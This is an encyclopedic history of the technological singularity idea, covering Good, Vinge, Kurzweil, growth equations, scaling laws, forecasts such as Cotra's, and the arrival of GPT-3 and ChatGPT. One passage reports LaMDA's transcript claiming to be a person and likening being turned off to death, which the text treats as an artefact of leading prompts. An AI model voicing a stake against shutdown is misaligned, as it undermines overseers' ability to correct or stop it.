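# The Technological Singularity in Public Debate About AI Since 2020

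## What the Singularity means, and where the idea stood before 2020

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothesised point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. In most versions, people build a program that is better than they are at designing programs. It designs a better successor, the successor does the same, and human thought no longer limits the pace of progress. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In other versions, the greater intelligence comes from brain implants or biology, while others are based on the general acceleration of technology and give AI no special role.

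The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology borrowed from both fields. Some used the idea of infinity to convey speed, while others used the black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer sees nothing, to convey ignorance about the future. A good deal of later confusion comes from mixing these two meanings. In 2019 the subject still belonged mainly to futurists, online forums and a small research community. By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were saying in public that the Singularity had begun or was about to begin.

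### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Accounts of the idea usually start with an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design some of the first computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase does not mention thinking machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology*, is about a different crisis, in which technology had outgrown the space and political organisation available to it.

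The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

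Some people saw no point in building a machine as clever as a man when human brains are so much easier to make in the ordinary way. Good replied that if engineers could reach the human level at all, they could probably go well past it for double the cost. He wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. His guess about the method was better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, taught by positive and negative reinforcement, with a high command of ordinary language.

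The name in its present sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as a "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The text that people still cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. In it, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range of dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

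Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He deliberately left open what would follow. Human beings can run "what if" simulations in their heads, which lets them solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, and Vinge expected the next step to be as large. Science-fiction writers had already noticed an opaque wall across the future, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe. In Vinge's reading, von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

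Vinge also predicted in the essay that the Singularity would loom over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace" and still come as a surprise. He described what would happen if the Singularity never came. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate increasingly complex design work, very powerful machines would never wake up, and an age of plenty would also be the end of progress. By 2005 Vinge had distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the passage through the Singularity is very short, from a soft takeoff. A soft takeoff takes years, according to *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended.

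Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of speech-recognition and reading machines, brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005 with the book *The Singularity Is Near*. The argument rests on the "law of accelerating returns", which Kurzweil had set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). According to this law, technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of technology to build the next. As a technology becomes more useful, it also attracts more money, which raises the rate of improvement itself. By Kurzweil's count, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the turn of the century. Extending this pattern, Kurzweil projected that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

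In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, dates he repeated in a 2024 sequel. He described the Singularity as a change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history, which people go through by merging with their machines. He thought we could say a good deal about life after the Singularity, which Vinge had doubted.

### Three meanings that do not fit together

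By 2007 the word "Singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a self-taught AI theorist and founder of a small research institute in California, sorted its users into three schools. He stated a modest core claim and a stronger claim for each school.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own past expect too little | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision |
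| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally clever mind could foresee what such minds will do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

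Superintelligence here means minds far beyond the best human ones at nearly all mental work. Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster is then predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after much faster minds have taken it over, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

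Kurzweil's own dates have this problem. If machines match people in 2029 and start helping to improve machines, Good's argument suggests that progress would depart from his smooth curve well before 2045. The strong event-horizon claim also has a weakness, because an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer, arguing that you must play at its level to know where it will move. But a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

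Vinge's 1993 text defines the Singularity in more than one way, although Yudkowsky credited Vinge with the event horizon meaning and treated it as the original. Vinge calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity in one place and the "intellectual runaway" its essence in another, and elsewhere defines it as the point where existing models fail. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg noted the same mixture and collected nine meanings from the literature, most of which fall into the same three groups. One is literal infinite progress in finite time, which few if any writers find plausible. Another, contrary to the usual picture, places the Singularity at the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.

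### When growth reaches infinity and when it does not

A quantity with a fixed doubling time never becomes infinite. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years and a millionfold in 40, but it remains finite at any later date. The curve also has no special moment, because shifting an exponential along the time axis gives the same curve multiplied by a constant. The "knee" where it seems to turn upward therefore depends on the scale of the graph.

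A different kind of growth does reach infinity. Let x be the level of technology and x0 its level at the start, and suppose that

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

Here k sets the pace, and a measures how far the growth rate itself rises as x rises. With a equal to zero this is ordinary exponential growth. With a above zero, separating the variables and integrating gives

x(t) = (x0^(−a) − a·k·t)^(−1/a)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time 1/(a·k·x0^a), when x has no finite value. Each doubling of x takes 2^(−a) times as long as the one before, so the times for infinitely many doublings add up to a finite total.

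The best-known example goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Yudkowsky put it into a few lines in 1996. Suppose AI systems do all the work of designing faster computers, and each doubling of speed costs them two years of their own thinking time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months, and

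2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The speed reaches about a thousand times the original at the tenth doubling, a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and about a million times at the twentieth, two minutes before the year ends. These figures follow from the formula with a equal to 1 and k·x0 equal to one quarter per year. If a is only 0.1 and the first doubling still takes two years, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the speed becomes infinite after about 30 years.

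In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tried to find where exponential growth turns into a singularity. He assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. As long as a constant number of people add knowledge at a constant rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers do the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, the same assumption produces a singularity at a definite date. Moravec conceded that the assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. If speed merely rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) generalized the result to speed that rises as a power of knowledge. Any exponent above 1 gives a singularity,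 but its date recedes without limit as the exponent approaches 1.

The dispute depends on an exponent that nobody had measured for AI research. The same exponent appears in economists' models of how knowledge grows. Sandberg found that economists usually chose equations that rule out the explosion, on the ground that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He thought they ruled it out too quickly, since a model can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near its singularity. One example in his survey is Michael Kremer's model of population, in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. It reduces to growth in proportion to the square of population, the same equation as in the four-year example. The equation had some use, but real population growth departed from it in the 1970s and never became infinite.

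The growth Kurzweil described is finite at every date, so his Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. In his simplest model, computer power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computer power, which gives exponential growth. Adding a budget that also grows exponentially produces a double exponential, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is extremely fast, but Kurzweil wrote that growth only appears infinite from a limited human point of view.

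The four-year example also has a weakness, because it treats thinking speed as the only limit on designers. Yudkowsky, one of its best-known advocates, identified this problem in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had much faster or slower computers. He guessed that the doubling time of Moore's law would change from eighteen months to seventeen with faster computers or nineteen with slower ones, because the engineers were not short of computing power. The feedback loop closes only when machines replace the engineers, and even then chip factories and experiments take time.

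### Objections made before 2020, and the replies

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, argued that Kurzweil had mistaken S-curves for exponentials. An S-curve, or logistic curve, obeys dX/dt = r·(K − X)·X, where X is the growing quantity and K is its ceiling. While X is small compared with K, K − X hardly changes and growth looks exponential. As X approaches K, growth slows and the curve flattens. An observer with only early data cannot tell where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

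Kurzweil agreed that single technologies follow S-curves. He wrote in 2001 that Moore's law was itself one and would end no later than 2019. But computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, with each new method taking over as the old one reached its limits. This describes the twentieth century well, and it gives some reason to expect another successor, though no guarantee. Physics does limit growth in the long run. Sandberg pointed out that the space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so growth that needs material resources cannot stay exponential for ever. However, those limits are very far off, and growth along a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would still produce everything Vinge described before it levelled off.

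In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress toward understanding intelligence slows as it advances, because each step in understanding a natural system such as the brain requires more specialised knowledge than the last. They called this the "complexity brake". In the growth formula, the brake lowers the exponent, and growth becomes slower than exponential if the exponent falls below 1. Some critics cited as support the number of patents per thousand technical workers, which peaked in the second half of the nineteenth century and then declined, though this is at best a rough proxy for invention.

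Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a short set of instructions may still be very hard to understand, and the genome works only inside a developing body. Good's paper already contained a better answer. Allen's argument applies only if people must understand intelligence before they can build it. Good had suggested that a detailed knowledge of meaning might not be necessary, because a suitably designed neural network would largely take care of it by learning.

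In 2006 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, criticized a chart on which Kurzweil had plotted milestones from the first cells to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kelly showed that such a line ends at "now" whatever year its author draws it, so a chart drawn in 1900 would have placed the Singularity around 1900. Anyone who lists milestones remembers recent ones in finer detail, so the gaps shrink toward the present, much as the intervals shrink in the four-year example. Kurzweil produced a version with milestones from fifteen independent lists, which answers the charge that he had picked the events to suit himself. It doesn't answer Kelly's objection, because all fifteen compilers also lived in the present. The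 objection seems decisive against the milestone chart, but it doesn't apply to the figures on computing cost, which are plotted against ordinary calendar dates.

Other critics objected to the style of reasoning more than to any one step of it. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) complained that people arrive at the Singularity by taking exponential growth and working it "through to its logical conclusion", and that the boldness of the result then weakens their doubts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was milder in *The Singularity Is Far*, where he said he would not spend his life worrying about the Singularity, chiefly because far easier problems come first.

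### The people who used the word

Before 2020 the Singularity had a small, recognisable following. Much of it met on the mailing list of the Extropians, a mostly Californian movement of the 1990s that hoped to use technology to extend human life and intelligence without limit. Their early list of frequently asked questions defined the Singularity as the time when technological development would be at its fastest. Yudkowsky dismissed this definition because it came with no argument. The post *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* shows subscribers sharing Kurzweil's essay in early 2001. Max More, the movement's founder, later discussed the term's history with Kurzweil. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More credited the term's popularity to Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*.

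Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who started the AI company DeepMind in 2010, spoke at that year's Summit. In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited institute with a ten-week summer programme and short courses for executives. Its stated mission was to apply "exponential technologies" to humanity's problems. This is the mildest form of the idea of accelerating change and has little to do with machines that design their successors.

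The researchers who cared most about those machines were meanwhile dropping the word. The Singularity Institute sold its Summit to Singularity University in 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute early in 2013. That year, in the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky kept Good's term and distinguished it from the general speed-up that people called a Singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the same in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring the subject to scientists and company founders. He explained that "singularity" had been used in too many senses and had taken on too many techno-utopian associations. Engineers building products preferred "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, meaning AI that can do about as wide a range of mental work as a person. OpenAI's 2018 charter is about AGI and never mentions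 a Singularity.

Reputation was part of the reason. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a Scientific American blogger introduced Yudkowsky as one of the smart people who believe things "I find preposterous", alongside a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. Comparisons with religion were common enough that Yudkowsky had listed "geek religion" as a dreaded fourth meaning of "Singularity".

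The argument behind the Singularity was more respected than the term itself. In 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of researchers who had presented work at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015. One question, which did not use the word "Singularity", described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the chances at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

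## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 and the return of the idea among forecasters and online forums

Good's argument begins with a machine that can design machines as well as people can, and in 2019 nobody had a convincing plan for building one. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, published two papers that some readers took for such a plan. One showed that language models improve predictably as they get larger. The other introduced GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger than its predecessor, which could do tasks that nobody had trained it for. Neither paper is about a singularity. Bloggers, forum members and the staff of one large foundation connected them to the idea, though most of them preferred other words for it.

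### The scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that estimates the probability of each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

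Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss falls as a power of each resource, provided the others are plentiful. For computing power C, with C0 a constant,

L = (C0/C)^0.050

The exponent is 0.076 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

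Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters if only the model grows, or about a million times as much computing along the computing-power curve. Returns diminish steeply, so each further improvement requires more resources than the one before, whereas in the growth equations behind the Singularity each doubling comes sooner than the last. The scaling laws themselves therefore do not describe an intelligence explosion. They mattered because they meant a company could buy progress and roughly estimate the price in advance. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening at the upper end of their curves, although they noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

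They also worked out that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data, advice that led to models as large as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected this advice with a model called Chinchilla, showing that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Developers then divided their computing budgets differently, and the loss kept falling predictably.

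### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a much larger model would be better at picking up new tasks. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind; GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Until then, a developer who wanted a language model to translate or answer questions usually trained it further on thousands of examples of that task. With GPT-3, the user wrote an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues, and the parameters did not change. Researchers call this few-shot learning.

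GPT-3 answered 65% of 374 SAT analogy questions correctly when given examples in the prompt. Applicants to American colleges had averaged 57%, and guessing yields 20%. Given the invented word "farduddle", defined as jumping up and down really fast, it wrote a plausible sentence about a child's "crazy farduddles". About 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from real ones and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would yield 50%. They were right 86% of the time with articles from a deliberately bad model.

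GPT-3 could rarely unscramble a word from an instruction alone, but when the prompt included examples, it solved several kinds of scrambled-word puzzle a good part of the time. No model tested could reverse the letters of a word. Such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web, so Brown and colleagues took the improvement with examples as a sign that the model was learning the task from the prompt. They were less sure about other tasks, where it might only have been recognising something from its training.

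"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, listed many weaknesses. The model contradicted itself over longer passages, had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. The paper said that scaling up text prediction alone would probably run into limits, and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images. Developers of later models added all three.

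GPT-3 impressed specialists because it worked much like GPT-2. Participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, also called the behaviour surprising. Public excitement followed in July 2020, when OpenAI let selected outsiders use the model and they began posting its poems and computer code. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 still made very silly mistakes.

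### From text prediction to the scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous American essayist Gwern Branwen turned these results into a claim about AGI. In *The scaling hypothesis*, an essay dated 28 May, the week of the GPT-3 paper, Branwen (2020) argued that intelligence is nothing more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. If so, reasoning and planning will appear when developers make the network bigger, because those abilities help it to predict, and developers do not have to discover how they work.

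*The Scaling Hypothesis* explains why predicting text might be enough. A model first learns that some letters are more common than others, then how to spell, then which words occur together. Each stage reduces the error by less than the one before. A model that writes "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" has got one letter wrong, which hardly affects its average error. But to avoid such mistakes, it must keep track of who Janelle is. The remaining errors concern cause and effect, or what one character knows about another. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits of error per character and asked how anyone could deny that a model that predicted text that well understood it.

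Branwen's essay also gives reasons for doubt. Branwen had never found the argument convincing, because a model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing trivia without learning to reason. Branwen had also expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not. The evidence was therefore one more point on a curve, plus abilities that nobody had predicted from it. Branwen raised the question of whether anyone knew what a still larger model would learn, and answered, "Not that I know of." Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made fun of such extrapolation by proposing that the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters, which is 2 to the power of 42.

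The essay's claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, is wrong because the first number is in bits and the second is in nats, the units based on natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was about a quarter, and the two models were also tested on different text. Correcting the error does not weaken the essay's argument and, if anything, strengthens it, because a smaller drop in loss brought the same jump in ability.

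Branwen attacked AI experts for having no model of how progress happens, and ended the introduction by asking of the 2020s, "sigmoid or singularity?" A sigmoid is an S-curve, so the question restated the old dispute between Modis and Kurzweil. But the scaling hypothesis only concerns how AI might reach AGI. Getting from AGI to a Singularity still requires Good's loop, and the essay adds no evidence about that.

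One sceptical forum post, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, predicted that bigger models would be useful without being "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast now looks wrong. But the purest form of the scaling hypothesis has not fully held up either, since much of the later progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning and from letting models work on a problem for longer. In a May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen still reported that "the curves have not bent", and complained that researchers who had once dismissed scaling now found it boringly obvious.

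### Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed

If computing power drives progress, a forecaster can try to estimate how much AGI requires and when someone will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra did this for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as having about $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety. She shared her report in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, a post that asked readers not to spread its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter because the numbers were still changing.

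Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", a term she used instead of "AGI" or "Singularity" for AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times its present rate. She estimated how much computing it would take from comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One anchor is the computation in a human's years of learning. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, to grow up and learn a profession, the total is 10^24 operations. OpenAI had used about 3 × 10^23 to train GPT-3. Another anchor, far larger, counts the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history. Others assume a network about as large as the brain and estimate how much training it would need, depending on whether it gets feedback on its actions after seconds or after years. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*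 explains that Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were too low.

She then projected how fast spending would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve, and arrived at roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. One reader compared her method to a climate model, and earlier forecasts to merely extending a temperature chart.

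Cotra's approach held up better than her date. In "What Happened With Bio Anchors?", a February 2026 review on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*, Scott Alexander traced most of the error to one number. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition and had acknowledged spending the least time on this part. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective computing power, which counts both more chips and better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. If transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computing power as GPT-3, the wait from 2020 is about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Cotra's own date was later than either because she also allowed for much larger requirements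 and for spending that could not keep growing so fast.

Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that the method was unsound, since some new approach to AI would make the anchors irrelevant before the 2050s. Alexander found that no such approach had appeared by early 2026, though Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late. In August 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040 and put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at 15%. By March 2026, she thought there was a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research within the year, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* on Planned Obsolescence.

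Ajeya Cotra had avoided the word "singularity", but readers used it in the comments on her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. One described human history as a faster-than-exponential curve "leading to singularity around 2047". Another argued that Kurzweil's and Moravec's gradual version of the idea had held up better than Yudkowsky's sudden one.

### Explosive growth, PASTA and Moore's law for everything

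The date 2047 comes from Cotra's colleague David Roodman, who fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The growth rate has risen over that period, taking thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% but only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. The equation that fits best makes output infinite at a finite date, which is 2047 in Roodman's version.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, examined whether this idea was plausible in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double the economy every two to three years. He explained past growth much as Kremer had, by a feedback loop between population and ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because richer families began to have fewer children, and growth per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year. AI systems that could replace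 workers and researchers would restore the loop, since an economy can turn extra output into more computers much faster than into more adults.

Davidson took seriously the objections that growth of 30% is far outside anything on record, that a few tasks machines cannot do might hold back all the rest, and that ideas seem to be getting harder to find. In the most thorough survey of experts he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, though nobody had asked them about AI. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was also plausible. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, called it balanced and thought-provoking. The report's summary discusses output "going to infinity in finite time" but does not use the word "singularity".

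Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, explained this research in plain language in "The Most Important Century", a series of blog posts that began in July 2021. The series centered on PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", which is the same idea as Good's machine. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He argued in one post that ordinary growth must be a brief episode, because another 8,200 years of 2% growth would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. In his view, people who expect ordinary growth to go on indefinitely are making the wilder claim. The arithmetic is right, but growth could end at any time in those thousands of years, so the argument alone gives no reason to expect anything unusual in this century.

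Altman wrote for a wider public in "Moore's Law for Everything" (March 2021). He predicted that thinking software would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and would do almost everything, including scientific discovery, within a few decades. One sentence describes an intelligence explosion, a "recursive loop of innovation" in which smart machines help people make smarter ones, but the essay does not mention the Singularity. Most of it is about economics. Altman argued that as the price of labour fell toward zero, goods would become cheap and wealth would collect with the owners of companies and land. He proposed taxing both at 2.5% of their value each year and paying the proceeds to every adult. The essay's title refers to the idea that prices would halve every two years, for housing and education as well as electronics. That halving did not begin, though the five-year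 prediction came true.

The underlying ideas had changed less than the vocabulary. These writers probably avoided the word "singularity" partly because it still had the reputation that had led Bostrom to drop it, and partly because growth rates or lists of automated jobs are easier to check than whether the future has become unpredictable.

### Doubts about the models and about the trend

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published the best-known early critique of GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their tests. In one test story, a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the person's death. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, and that more data would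 improve its imitation of language without giving it any understanding of the world. Later models answer such questions correctly, so the examples are no longer good evidence of what text prediction cannot learn. Their criticism that GPT-3 was unreliable has held up better, because language models still produce fluent falsehoods.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made a broader case in March 2021. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which combines words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Most of their paper covers other problems, including the energy used in training, the prejudices in text from the web, and datasets too large for anyone to inspect. The paper became famous partly because Google had demanded that Gebru, who helped lead an AI ethics team there, withdraw it or remove her name. She left in December 2020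 and says Google fired her. The paper's practical warnings have held up well, but the parrot description has been a poor predictor of ability, since later models solve problems whose answers appear nowhere in their training data. Test scores cannot settle the philosophical question of whether such a system means anything by its words.

Neither criticism applies to the economic version of the Singularity, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested in a paper first circulated in 2015 and published in January 2021. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers can replace people and ordinary goods. If substitution is easy, ever cheaper computing takes over a growing share of the economy, until growth depends on computing alone and speeds up without limit. If it is hard, people spend a shrinking share of their income on computing, and the work that machines cannot do limits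 growth. As a singularity approaches, productivity growth should therefore accelerate, and the share of national income that goes to owners of capital should climb toward 100%. Most of the signs Nordhaus looked for were missing. A few measures were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away at least.

That conclusion still held at the end of 2022, and even in 2026 the world economy was growing by only a few per cent a year. Nordhaus deserves credit for stating in advance what would count as evidence, but his tests would give little warning of a change that began inside a few AI laboratories and showed up late in the national accounts.

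Modis returned to the milestone chart in 2021. Twenty years earlier he had compiled 28 turning points in the history of the universe, which supporters of the Singularity had used for their own curves. He now calculated that if the intervals had kept shrinking exponentially, five more milestones of the same importance should already have occurred, but he could see none. His own S-curve put the next two at about 2033 and 2078. This was a fair test of the chart, which failed it, but the count depends on Modis's judgement of recent events, and Kelly had shown that such judgements are unreliable. Counting the arrival of capable AI as a milestone would add only one, which is fewer than the exponential curve predicts and earlier than the S-curve does.

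### 2022: earlier dates and a chatbot called a person

Metaculus is a website where volunteers predict events and are scored on accuracy. Over a few months in the spring of 2022, its median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI moved from around 2040 to before 2030. To qualify, a single system would have to pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human by conversation. It would also have to do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, resolve ambiguous pronouns and learn an old Atari game. The largest shifts followed new models from Google and DeepMind, including Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures and control a robot arm. The requirements fall well short of the ability to do most human work, which is what AGI usually means, but people often quoted the new date as a forecast of AGI.

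Forecasters had reason to think they had underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected a score of about 13% by the middle of 2022, but a Google model reached 50%. Yet in a survey that summer, machine-learning researchers' median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was about 2060, almost the same as six years earlier.

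Language models reached a wider public in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told The Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had been testing it for hateful language and came to this belief after long conversations with it about religion and rights. In the transcript he published, LaMDA wrote that it was "in fact, a person" and that being turned off would be like death. Google replied that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed the claim and found no evidence for it and much against it. The company put Lemoine on leave for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

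The transcript is poor evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had opened the subject by telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and a model trained to continue a conversation will usually build on such a premise. The writer Janelle Shane illustrated this by interviewing GPT-3 as if it were a squirrel, and it described a squirrel's life just as readily. Few people could judge LaMDA for themselves, because Google had not released it to the public. Sentience is also separate from the Singularity. Good's argument does not depend on whether the machine feels anything, although Vinge's talk of computers that "wake up" had always made the two easy to confuse.

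## Late 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT brings the idea into general news

Google had kept LaMDA to itself, but on 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a capable chatbot that anyone could use for free on a web page. It was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to hold a conversation. It reached 100 million monthly users early in 2023, as Wallace-Wells recalled in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025). Altman later called the release a public service. According to OODA Loop, a technology analysis site, he thought AI would be so capable within five years that encountering it for the first time then would be profoundly destabilising.

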